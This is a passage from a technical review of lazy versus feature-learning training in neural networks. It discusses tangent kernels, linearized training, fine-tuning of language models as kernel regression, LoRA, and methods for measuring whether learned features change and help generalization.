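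They measured laziness in a small residual network after a single training step on handwritten digits, not in the language models. In that network, the departure from linearity shrank as 1/√L for a = 0.5. Their description of this test is incomplete. They say the step changed only one of the two matrices in a block, but the network had no nonlinear units, so its response to that change would be exactly linear at any depth.

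Later work supports the derivation but does less to settle the cause. Greg Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that a = 0.5 works best in practice. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, attribute the disagreement to the number of matrices in a block. A block with one matrix has no Δw₁Δw₂ term to preserve, so a = 0.5 is allowed. With two or more matrices, as in a transformer, keeping that term at the same order as the others requires a = 1. In their experiments on transformers modeled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a = 1 gave stable changes in features and a transferable learning rate, while a = 0.5 often did not.

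Results with other optimizers are mixed. *Don't be lazy* used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Pot and colleagues derived the corresponding rules for Scion, an optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices at once, and report that the learning rate transferred across depth in language and image models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found consistently lower loss with a = 1 than with no depth scaling for several optimizers of this type. But in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best learning rate stayed the same whichever depth scaling the model used, so a shifting learning rate is not a reliable sign of lazy blocks.

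### Measured feature change in language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained a GPT model with 124 million parameters on web text, using six optimizers, and measured the cosine similarity between its weights and hidden states and their initial values. This similarity would stay close to one in the lazy regime. After 5,000 steps, both the weights and the hidden states had moved far from their initial values under every optimizer.

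This is evidence against a lazy account of pretraining as a whole. It does not test whether individual blocks are nearly linear in their own weights, since the hidden states change with a = 0.5 too. It also does not show that the changes were useful.

Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on how changing the optimizer affects the loss. After about 2,000 steps, it shifted the loss by nearly the same amount on all validation text, so the relative difficulty of predicting different pieces of text barely changed. Between Adam and Muon, two widely used optimizers, the shift was 0.07. All the models started from the same weights and trained on the same text, but their hidden states grew less alike as training went on.

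A matching pattern of losses therefore does not guarantee matching hidden states. The models may still be more alike inside than their cosine similarity suggests, because rotating all the hidden states together lowers that similarity without changing the relations between inputs. Changing the training text affected the loss more than changing the optimizer did. The shared pattern did not appear when one model was trained on web pages and another on academic papers or computer code.

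The tangent kernel is harder to track at this scale. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) computes a version of it for the hidden states of Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The calculation checked a formula on models that had finished pretraining, so it does not show how much the kernel had changed during training.

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel through training, but in a vision transformer and on only ten examples. Most of the change came in the first 50 of 800 passes through the data. From about pass 219 on, the kernel looked the same at every checkpoint.

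## Late training and fine-tuning: a falling loss on features learned earlier

A network whose features stay fixed while its loss falls may still have features well suited to the task, because it could have learned them earlier in training.

Suppose a network with 100 inputs has a hidden unit that has already learned to compute the product x₁x₂x₃. The target in a new task is −5 times that product. Retraining one output weight is enough, and a single example determines its value. No feature changes, so this training is lazy in the strictest sense. But a fixed kernel with no preferred direction would typically need more than 100,000 examples to learn such a product well.

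The later part of a long training run might work like this in practice, and so might fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a new task.

### Switching to linearized training partway through

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested how good a network's features are at different points in training. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the data), they replaced the network with its linearization around its current weights. From then on, training could only reweight the features the network had at that point.

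Linearizing after three or four epochs gave an error at most a third as large as linearizing at the start, and linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as ordinary training for the full 200 epochs. The tangent kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs and then more slowly, at a roughly constant speed. The slowdown also occurred at a constant learning rate, so it was not just a result of the usual reduction in learning rate late in training.

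The later matches are less impressive than they sound, because a network linearized near the end of ordinary training is bound to do well. At the moment of the switch, the linearized network makes the same predictions as the original. Fort and colleagues reported the lowest test error it reached afterwards, which cannot be higher than the original network's error at the switch.

Fort and colleagues also copied a network partway through training and trained the copies further on differently ordered data. When they made the copies after the first two or three epochs, averaging the copies' final weights caused almost no increase in error. Copies made earlier ended up in separate regions of low loss, with higher error in between. The early epochs therefore determined which region the network would end up in, and they also changed its kernel quickly.

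### Does the kernel's improvement slow down?

Vyas and colleagues took the kernel from a partly trained convolutional network, discarded the network's predictions, and fitted the kernel from scratch to all 64,000 training images. The task was again to tell dogs from horses.

For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the extracted kernel hardly improved, and the network performed much like its starting kernel. The extracted kernel's test error then fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. It was still falling at the same rate when the measurements ended at epoch 32, when the network's training error was below 5 percent.

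Vyas and colleagues concluded that there was no transition to a slower phase, but they consider their results compatible with the earlier data. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of axes. Suppose a kernel's test error is 20 percent after one epoch, 10 percent after four, 5 percent after 16 and 2.5 percent after 64. The improvement slows from 3.3 percentage points per epoch to 0.05, which on linear axes looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one. But the error halves each time the training time quadruples, so on logarithmic axes the line is straight.

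Logarithmic axes do not account for the result of the experiment with copied networks, because that experiment measured something other than the kernel's test error. But a network could settle into one region of low loss early and still improve its features at a steady proportional rate.

### Training again with the final kernel

If training consists of learning a kernel and then using it, the final kernel should be enough to reproduce the network's performance. Geiger and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, froze the tangent kernel at the end, and trained again with the frozen kernel. This gave essentially the same test error as the original network at every width tested. During the original training, the kernel had grown in a pattern that followed the two classes.

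The final kernel has an unfair advantage because it fits the same labels that shaped it. Vyas and colleagues removed this advantage by fitting the kernel to new images from the same task. The kernel still performed about as well as a network trained on the same number of images.

They also varied the amount of data used to train the network, but always fit its final kernel to just 500 images. The test error of this fit kept falling as the network's training set grew from 500 to about a million images. Since the kernel stays fixed during each fit, the improvement must come from features learned beforehand. No single kernel they tested improved with more data as fast as the network did, because the network's features kept improving too.

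### A kernel that keeps moving within a narrow cone

A late phase in which the kernel changes slowly is not necessarily lazy. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between kernels from different times in the same run as one minus their cosine similarity, so a distance of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees.

After about 2,000 training steps, the distance between the measured kernel and its earlier self at any chosen reference point first rose and then levelled off. Zhou and colleagues call this the cone effect, because the kernel keeps moving but stays within a narrow range of directions. The distance would have stayed at zero if the kernel had frozen, and would have kept growing if it had drifted steadily in a new direction.

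A kernel with a constant part and a fluctuating part could produce this pattern. If the fluctuating part is a third as large as the constant part and unrelated from one time to the next, the kernels at any two times are about 0.1 apart, however far apart the times are. Such fluctuations need not be useful, so the distance curves alone do not show whether the late changes improve the features.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by switching from ordinary to linearized training at different times and continuing to step 10,000. Later switches gave better test performance, especially after step 2,000. Ordinary training therefore still produced gains in the late phase that reweighting fixed features could not.

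"On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics" presents the cone effect as a correction to Fort and colleagues (2020), to whom it attributes the view that the late phase is lazy. But Fort and colleagues also reported that the kernel kept changing. They found nearly linear late training only at very low learning rates, where ordinary training lost its advantage over linearized training after the first few epochs. At the higher rates used in practice, ordinary training kept an advantage until epoch 30 to 90. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in learning rate.

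A follow-up paper, *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), also tests how sensitive training is to tiny perturbations. Two copies of a network were trained on identical batches, but one received a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ at a chosen step. In VGG-16, a perturbation before about step 2,500 led the two final networks to disagree on many test images and lie in separate low-loss regions. Later perturbations had little effect. In ResNet-20, this sensitivity fell between steps 100 and 500, about when the network's kernel began to change more slowly.

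These results come from image classifiers, and the first cone-effect paper includes a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing with no clear division into phases.

### When fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a lot, so it may need only a small further change. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked when this change is small enough for the pretrained model's tangent kernel to describe it. They require that the model stay close to its linearization and that its gradients stay close to their pretrained values.

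One common way to fine-tune a model for a classification task is to add a new output layer and train it to give the labels. Another is to use a prompt that turns the task into the kind of problem used in pretraining, so that the pretrained output layer works without modification. To classify a movie review, for example, the prompt adds "This is ___" to the end, and the label depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "great" or "terrible" in the blank.

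Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning with a prompt becomes a kernel method as width grows, provided that wider pretrained models get closer and closer to solving the task before fine-tuning. Each weight update depends on the size of the error, so if a model starts near the right answers, its weights do not move far.

The laziness measure κ from the first section leads to the same intuition because it is proportional to the distance between the starting outputs and the right answers. In the earlier one-weight model, starting ten times closer to the answer has exactly the same effect on the features as multiplying the output scale by ten.

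The usual tangent kernel describes plain gradient descent, but language models are often trained with Adam. Early in training and at small learning rates, Adam depends mainly on the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. Malladi and colleagues therefore derived a second kernel for Adam, ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)). This kernel describes only the early stage of training, which they argue is enough for a short fine-tuning run.

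### Results on fourteen language tasks

They tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, with 16 or 64 examples per class. Each experiment used five random training sets. They counted a task as solved by the kernel if kernel regression reached at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance. They found that the kernel solved 12 of 14 tasks, and that fine-tuning itself showed kernel behavior on eight of those.

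The table gives the average accuracy for some of the tasks, with prompts, plain stochastic gradient descent and 64 examples per class.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Pretrained model's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative phrase (MPQA) | 84.8% | 81.2% |
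| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Without prompts, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt.

Fine-tuning consistently failed to show kernel behavior on the last four tasks in the table and on MNLI, another test of whether one sentence implies another. Malladi and colleagues suspect that poor prompts were the cause. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. MPQA inputs are often one or two words long, but the prompt was written to follow a full sentence. For SNLI and MNLI, inserting "Maybe" between the two sentences often produced ungrammatical text.

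This explanation is plausible, but how close the model starts to the right answers does not by itself predict where its kernel will work. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, yet its kernel did poorly on both. It started near chance on QNLI and on RTE, a third test of implication, and its kernel did comparatively well on them.

The criteria for kernel behavior were also lenient. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The features counted as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2, so a kernel whose entries had all doubled would pass. SNLI and MNLI passed this test although fine-tuning beat the kernel by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the test can miss changes that matter. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying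 measurements.

Even if the kernel performs well, that does not prove that fine-tuning was lazy either. On AG News, the kernel nearly matched the fine-tuned model, but the best Adam runs did not show kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the task could be solved with fixed features and a very small learning rate, but that the search for the best settings had picked a larger rate.

### Fine-tuning with low-rank updates

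Many developers fine-tune only a small number of added weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each pretrained weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts a correction BA, the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 16,000 weights instead of a million.

The kernel account could explain why so few weights can be enough. In the version Malladi and colleagues analyze, B starts random and A starts at zero. If G is the gradient of the output with respect to W, the gradient at initialization is BᵀG with respect to A and zero with respect to B. The kernel is therefore computed from a random projection of each input's original gradient. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so the kernel stays about the same up to a constant factor.

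The match improves as the rank k increases. For a single weight matrix, the typical relative error in a gradient's squared length is at most about √(2/k), which is 50 percent at rank 8 and 18 percent at rank 64. Errors from different matrices partly cancel. Malladi and colleagues found that low-rank and full fine-tuning performed similarly on several tasks, and that the kernels of the two methods also performed similarly.

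The argument applies only when full fine-tuning already behaves like a kernel method. A low-rank update does not by itself show that training is lazy, because the first large gradient step that Ba and colleagues studied was nearly rank one and still changed the features of the whole hidden layer.

Malladi and colleagues tested only one model, which fills in blanks, and used small training sets. Their theory also allows for models that predict the next token, but they did not test any. The broader idea that fine-tuning is linear remains contested, and the 2025 follow-up on the cone effect cites work showing that linearized training alone does not capture how networks behave later in training.

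### When fine-tuning should change the features

Staying close to the pretrained features is not always best. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) worked out when it helps in a diagonal linear network. Each input has its own hidden weight and output weight, and their product determines the input's coefficient. A second set of weights allows negative coefficients.

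After pretraining, the network keeps its hidden weights and resets its output weights to a value γ. Many sets of coefficients fit a small fine-tuning dataset exactly. Anguita and colleagues proved that gradient descent picks the set with the lowest total cost, where each input's cost depends on a feature strength

s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²

Here b is the input's coefficient from pretraining and c is the overall size of the weights at the start of pretraining. The number λ runs from −1, when the starting weight is all in the output layer, to 1, when it is all in the hidden layer. Giving an input a new coefficient z costs about

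- z²/(2s) if s is much larger than z,
- (|z|/2)(ln(4|z|/s) − 1) if s is much smaller than |z|.

The first penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, which favors spreading the fit over many inputs, as in lazy training. The second grows almost in proportion to the coefficient, which favors using a few inputs, as in the feature-learning regime. In both cases, inputs that mattered in pretraining have a larger s and a smaller penalty for reuse.

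The table uses the exact formula with c = 0.001 and γ = 0 to compare the penalty for a coefficient of 1 on two inputs. The first input had the same coefficient in pretraining, and the second was not used in pretraining.

| Relative scale λ | Cost of a new input, compared with a reused one | Power with which the cost of a reused input grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 times | 1.96 |
| 0 | 13 times | 1.89 |
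| −0.9 | 3.9 times | 1.43 |
| −0.99 | 2.4 times | 1.23 |

Lowering λ makes the network more selective among pretrained features, but weakens its preference for them over new ones. Anguita and colleagues proved that no starting weights can maximize both. Which compromise generalizes best depends on how the tasks overlap:

| Inputs that the new task depends on | Best way to fine-tune |
|---|---|
| The same as in pretraining | Lazily, with a strong preference for pretrained features |
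| Only some of those in pretraining | In between, reusing pretrained features but selecting among them |
| None of those in pretraining | With feature learning and little dependence on pretraining |

If c or γ is very large, fine-tuning is lazy but pretraining gives no benefit, because every input has about the same strength. If there is too little pretraining data, the pretrained coefficients are inaccurate. A negative λ can then help even when both tasks use the same inputs, because it lets fine-tuning correct the coefficients.

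The formulas for test error rely on a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they agreed with simulations of the model. Anguita and colleagues then pretrained ResNet-18 on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two, repeating this for 50 random splits. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved test accuracy after fine-tuning, as predicted, while larger weights throughout the network reduced it. The individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order, and the experiment did not control how many features the tasks shared.

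### What a fall in fine-tuning loss can show

Fitting the pretrained model's kernel to the fine-tuning examples shows how much of the improvement could come from reweighting pretrained features.

On movie reviews, the fine-tuned RoBERTa model was only half a percentage point more accurate than its pretrained kernel, so its accuracy is almost no evidence of new features. On classifying questions by type, the gap was 15 points. That was also the only task on which, with plain gradient descent, the kernel changed too much to pass Malladi and colleagues' test for fixed features. Together, the two measurements are good evidence that fine-tuning changed the features usefully on this task.

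A small gap does not show where the useful features came from. Fitting the kernel of the same network with random weights would help determine this. If the random kernel does much worse than the pretrained one, the model learned useful features during pretraining, even if fine-tuning added none.

Fine-tuning can also improve a network mostly by discarding features. Anguita and colleagues measured the effective number of dimensions in ResNet-18's final layer as (Σₖ vₖ)²/Σₖ vₖ², where vₖ is the variance along the kth principal direction. In the settings that their theory associates with the intermediate regime, fine-tuning reduced this number, and the remaining dimensions largely overlapped with the pretrained ones, so the representation had mainly narrowed to a part of what pretraining had produced.

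## Measuring features directly: shuffled labels, held-out regions and similarity scores

Since a falling test loss does not show whether a network's features changed, researchers also measure the features directly.

### Feature change and feature usefulness

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, separate how far a network's features move from how much the move helps. To measure usefulness, they fit a network and its tangent kernel to the same m training examples and subtract one test error from the other:

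Δ(m) = E_kernel(m) − E_network(m)

A positive gap means the network did better than its kernel. Its size depends on the amount of data. On a staircase function of 30 inputs, a fully connected network outperformed its kernel only after about 1,000 examples, but its error then became orders of magnitude lower. On CIFAR-10, the errors of a convolutional network and its kernel fell at a similar rate until about 10,000 examples.

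The staircase function has eight terms, and the longest is a product of seven inputs, which can be chosen from 30 in about two million ways. By the counting argument used earlier for sparse products, a kernel that treats all inputs alike can learn almost nothing about such a term from 20,000 examples. The term accounts for an eighth of the target's variance, so the kernel's error should stay above 12 percent of the variance. One of Göring and colleagues' networks reached a test loss of 0.0000002 with that many examples. On CIFAR-10, more of the target lies in the kernel's strong modes, so the kernel's error stays close to the network's for longer.

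The features can be good even when the gap is near zero. Göring and colleagues point out that a network can generalize well while hardly changing its features if the starting kernel already suits the task.

### Training on shuffled labels

A network can fit randomly shuffled labels, but it cannot learn anything about the task from them. Göring and colleagues used this to test measures of feature learning. A measure that reflects how useful the features are should give different results for true and shuffled labels.

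The first measure was the change in the tangent kernel, calculated as one minus the centered alignment between the kernels before and after training. By this measure, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with meaningless labels changed its features about as much as one trained with the real labels.

For the staircase function, with about 3,000 examples or more, the kernel changed more under true labels than under shuffled ones. When Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference disappeared, but test error changed little.

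This is surprising, because a larger output scale should have made training lazier and raised the error toward that of the kernel. The low error suggests that the rescaled network was still learning useful features, possibly because Göring and colleagues used AdamW. Its steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so the larger output scale may not have kept the weights close to their starting values. They also do not mention subtracting the starting output, which the rescaling makes 100 times larger. The experiment shows that kernel change is an unreliable sign of usefulness, but it doesn't cleanly compare lazy and feature-learning networks.

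Another common measure uses the activations of the last hidden layer. Göring and colleagues computed the eigenfunctions of that layer's kernel and counted how many they needed to capture 95 percent of the network's own output. A small number means the network relies on a few strong features. This measure also gave similar results for true and shuffled labels, on both CIFAR-10 and the staircase function.

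When they replaced the network's output with the true target, the measure tracked test error closely as the training set grew. Both calculations used the same eigenfunctions, but only the second compared them with the true target. The second measure therefore requires as much knowledge of the target as the test loss does, but it also gives information about where the useful structure is, since it can show that the last hidden layer already contains most of the target.

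Göring and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each feature takes up in a layer. The paper's text and one of its captions appear to contradict each other on whether true or shuffled labels produced the sparser pattern, so this measurement is hard to interpret.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is also a weak test, because the network hardly outperformed its kernel at most dataset sizes. Since the learned features offered little benefit to detect, even a good measure might have given similar results for the two kinds of labels. Together, the experiments show that features can change without becoming useful. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a version of MNIST with the labels encoded in the images, where richer training did not lead to better generalization.

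### Sparse features that raise the test error

Feature learning can also do harm when the labels are real. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks often classify images better in the lazy regime. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, 2022) attribute this to the small number of distinct features that such networks learn. With small starting weights or weight decay, the hidden units of a wide two-layer ReLU network align with a few directions. The trained network then behaves as if it had no more units than a fixed multiple of the number of training examples, however wide it is.

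This helps when the target depends on only a few directions, but some simple functions require many. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle and the target is constant. ReLU units pointing in all directions add up to exactly this constant. With eight evenly spaced units of equal weight, the sum varies by about 8 percent around the circle, and with four it varies by 41 percent. A network with few distinct units may therefore fit every training point and still be wrong between them.

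Petrini and colleagues calculated how fast the error falls for smooth targets on a sphere in d dimensions. With n training examples, the error falls as n to the power −2d/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel and −(d + 2)/(d − 1) for the feature-learning network. In more than two dimensions, the kernel's predictions are smoother than those of a network built from a few ReLU units, which have sharp kinks.

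| Input dimensions | Exponent, lazy | Exponent, feature learning | Error cut from ten times the data, lazy | Error cut from ten times the data, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1,000-fold | 320-fold |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 320-fold | 56-fold |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 170-fold | 22-fold |

For rough targets, the two exponents are equal. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations in two, three and five dimensions matched its result.

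Slightly deforming an image is the equivalent of moving smoothly around the sphere. Petrini and colleagues measured how much a network's output changed when they deformed test images so that each pixel moved by about one position. They divided this by how much the output changed when they added random noise of the same size. The ratio was consistently lower for lazy networks on three image collections.

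The feature-learning networks learned to ignore pixels at the edges of the images, which should help, but their test error was still higher. This supports the explanation without proving it, because the experiment did not vary sensitivity to deformations on its own. It also does not explain why convolutional networks do become less sensitive to deformations during training.

Convolutional networks can also learn features too strongly. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) varied the output scale of four such networks on CIFAR-100 and trained each to at least 99 percent training accuracy. In one ResNet, reducing the scale from 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.6 to 59.8 percent. In all four networks, accuracy fell when the scale was reduced below its best value. Yeom, Ha and Lee attribute this decline to hidden units that align too closely with a direction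 set by the training sample.

How useful features are also depends on the task used to test them. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at different output scales, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 to the last hidden layer. Stronger feature learning kept improving accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at first but dropped sharply at the strongest setting, and the test loss on CIFAR-10 did not reveal this drop.

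### Held-out regions of the input space

Test examples usually come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a low test loss does not show how a network behaves on inputs outside that distribution. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) therefore left part of the input space out of training.

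Each input was a pair of angles, which the network received as four numbers:

(cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂)

The task was exclusive or (XOR), where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of the two angles lies between 0 and 180 degrees, and 0 otherwise. The networks had 100 hidden units, and the size of the starting weights determined whether training was lazy. Both lazy and feature-learning networks solved the task in the region they trained on, but only the feature-learning networks were right in the held-out region.

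The answer depends only on the signs of the two sines. The feature-learning networks generalized because they did not use the cosines. The sine of 150 degrees equals the sine of 30 degrees, so a network that uses only sines gives the same output at both angles. If one of these angles is in the training region, the network's output is also correct at the other.

The lazy networks kept their random hidden weights, which projected the four input numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so the hidden layer preserved the cosines along with the sines. For example, the inputs (30°, 30°) and (150°, 30°) have the same answer, but the inner product of their four-number vectors is only 0.5, while each vector's inner product with itself is 2. A fixed kernel that compares inputs this way treats them as quite different, so a correction at one has little effect on the prediction at the other. The lazy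 networks could still fit the training region by combining many random features, but those features did not link an unfamiliar angle to its mirror image.

Brandon and colleagues also tested how the networks responded to noise. Adding noise to the angles affected both kinds of network about equally. When the researchers embedded the inputs in a higher-dimensional space and added noise there, the feature-learning networks were more robust, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions.

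A lazy network can sometimes generalize to unfamiliar inputs if its training examples are varied enough. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies the task of judging whether two symbols are the same. Its bound for lazy networks implies that the number of training symbols may have to grow as fast as the square of the input dimension. Ignoring constants, that means about 10,000 symbols for 100-dimensional inputs. Feature-learning networks need far fewer, because their hidden units can compare the two symbols directly by developing matching or opposite weights for them.

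### Why similarity scores can miss the difference

Researchers often compare two networks by scoring the similarity of their hidden activations. One method, Procrustes analysis, rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Centered kernel alignment, described in the first section for tangent kernels, can also compare activations.

In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) tested such scores on networks with one hidden layer that classified points in a square. Networks with small starting weights learned features, while those with large starting weights trained lazily. The two kinds scored as almost identical under Procrustes analysis. Centered alignment and canonical correlation analysis, another standard method, also showed only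 small differences.

Their alternative, metric similarity analysis, compares how two networks stretch small distances. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden activations with respect to a point's position in the square. The matrix G = JᵀJ then gives the squared length of any small step once the network has mapped it to the hidden layer. At each point, the method compares the squared lengths in the two networks and finds the directions in which their ratio is largest and smallest, λ_max and λ_min. The distance between the networks at that point is

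1 − √(λ_min/λ_max)

and the overall distance is the average over all points. It is zero if one network's stretching is the same as the other's, up to a constant factor at each point.

This can differ from the standard scores. For example, suppose one network leaves the square unchanged and another moves each point (x, y) to (x + 0.01 sin 100x, y). No point moves by more than 0.01, so the two would be nearly identical under Procrustes analysis. But the second network stretches small horizontal steps by a factor that varies between 0 and 2, while vertical steps keep their length, so the average distance is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

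By the new score, a lazy network and a feature-learning network in the experiment were much less alike than two networks in the same regime with different random starts. The feature-learning networks had stretched the space near the boundaries between classes and packed points together near the class centers. The lazy networks mostly kept the random pattern they started with.

The same sensitivity can be a drawback, since a fine ripple like the one in the example may not affect any of the network's answers. The score is computed without the correct answers, so it can be used to tell whether two networks have different features but not which features are more useful. It also requires a low-dimensional description of the inputs. Inputs that are points in a square or pairs of angles already have one, but for photographs an experimenter has to choose a few directions of variation to study.

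Chou and colleagues propose measuring manifold capacity, which does use the class labels. It describes how tightly a layer can pack its classes while keeping them linearly separable. It is approximately (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the radius of each class's cloud of activations relative to its distance from the origin, and D is the cloud's effective dimension. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2, and halving the radius raises it to 0.5.

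In two-layer networks on synthetic data, capacity distinguished between output scales better than accuracy, weight change or the alignment of hidden activations with the labels did. The alignment measure ranked some networks' starting features in the wrong order. Capacity also helped explain why some recurrent networks changed more than others during training. All of them finished with about the same capacity, but those that changed most had started with less. A small change in features can therefore mean that the features were good to begin with.

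### Reading features from the tangent kernel

A single score does not show what the features represent. The eigenvectors of the trained network's tangent kernel may show this, because each assigns one number to every input, as a feature does. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, compared these eigenvectors with features known in advance.

The first test used a two-layer network trained on 70 percent of the sums a + b modulo 29. Earlier work had shown that after grokking, such a network uses waves in a, b, a + b and a − b. The trained kernel had two groups of 56 strong eigenvectors. Lin measured how much each group overlapped with each family of waves, on a scale where 28 is a perfect match and random vectors score about 1.8. The first group matched the waves in a and b, with a score of 27.5 for the waves in a. The second matched the waves in a + b and a − b, with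 a score of 26.5 for the waves in a + b.

The first group was already present before training, and Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from its starting kernel, but the overlap scores do not show this. Waves of all 14 frequencies, with a sine and a cosine for each, span every function of a that averages to zero. Matching that whole space shows only that the eigenvectors depend on one number at a time, not that the cyclic order of the numbers has any special role. Lin explains that much of the starting kernel is zero unless two sums share a number in the same position, which is enough to produce such eigenvectors.

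The second group is better evidence of learning. Functions of a + b modulo 29 depend on the addition table. The overlap with them was small at the start of training and rose smoothly, fastest at about the time the network began to generalize. In the run Lin describes, a one-layer transformer learned waves of only two frequencies. The strongest eigenvectors for several of its layers matched those waves with scores of 3.9 to 4.0 out of 4.

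Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, using 1,024 passages from a collection of simple stories. The target features were grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. Lin compared the method with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

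| Property of the predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 properties. Lin cautions that the results are correlational, since the study did not show that intervening on these directions would change the model's behavior. The comparison also covered only the finished model, so it does not show when the features formed.

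### Combining the measurements

An experimenter can combine several of these tests on one network, such as one trained on 10,000 examples of the earlier target y = 2x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, with 100 random signs as inputs.

The first step is to train the network and its linearization on the same data and compare their test losses. For this target, the fixed-kernel formula gives a loss of 0.23 as a fraction of the starting value. If the network reaches 0.01, changing features has lowered the loss by 0.22. If the network also stops near 0.2, its features may still have changed, as they did earlier for this target. The linearized network must fit its training data as well as the original does, or the gap between their losses will be partly due to unfinished training. Repeating the comparison at several dataset sizes is also worthwhile.

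Even if the gap is positive, another fixed kernel might do as well as the network. Part of the network's advantage may come from giving more weight to the important input directions. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) suggests measuring this part by giving a fixed kernel the same weighting and refitting it. The rest of the gap comes from other changes in the features. On one task, fitting the same outputs took a squared weight norm of 1.64 million with a kernel on the raw inputs but only 38,700 with a kernel on the learned features.

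The second step is to measure kernel-task alignment before and after training on fresh examples, because alignment on the training examples can rise even if the labels are random. Suppose a kernel initially gives each of 100 training inputs a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with every other input. Training on random labels of +1 and −1 then adds 0.1 to the similarity of inputs with the same label and subtracts 0.1 from the similarity of inputs with different labels. Alignment with those labels rises from 0.10 to 0.74, although the change doesn't help predict the labels of new inputs.

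The third step is to train a copy of the network on shuffled labels and measure how well its kernel aligns with the true labels of the same fresh examples. If alignment rises only in the network trained on true labels, the rise came from the labels. If it rises equally in both, it probably came from the inputs or from a general effect of training. Even if the two kernels change by similar amounts, the features learned from true labels may still be useful, because memorizing shuffled labels also changes features.

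The last step is to test the network on a held-out region, which has to be chosen with care. An obvious choice here is to leave out every example in which x₂ and x₃ are both −1. But on the remaining examples, the target is identical to

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃

In the held-out region, the original target equals 3x₁ and this function equals −x₁. The second function is also a merged staircase, so gradient descent should find it more easily. A network could therefore pick out exactly the right three inputs and still fail the test. In the XOR task, by contrast, a network that uses only the sines has enough to determine the answer in a held-out region whose mirror images are in the training data. Success there is good evidence that the network found the relevant inputs, but it doesn't show how the network would handle other kinds of input.

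The table gives the most likely reading of some combined results, assuming that both networks fit their training data equally well.

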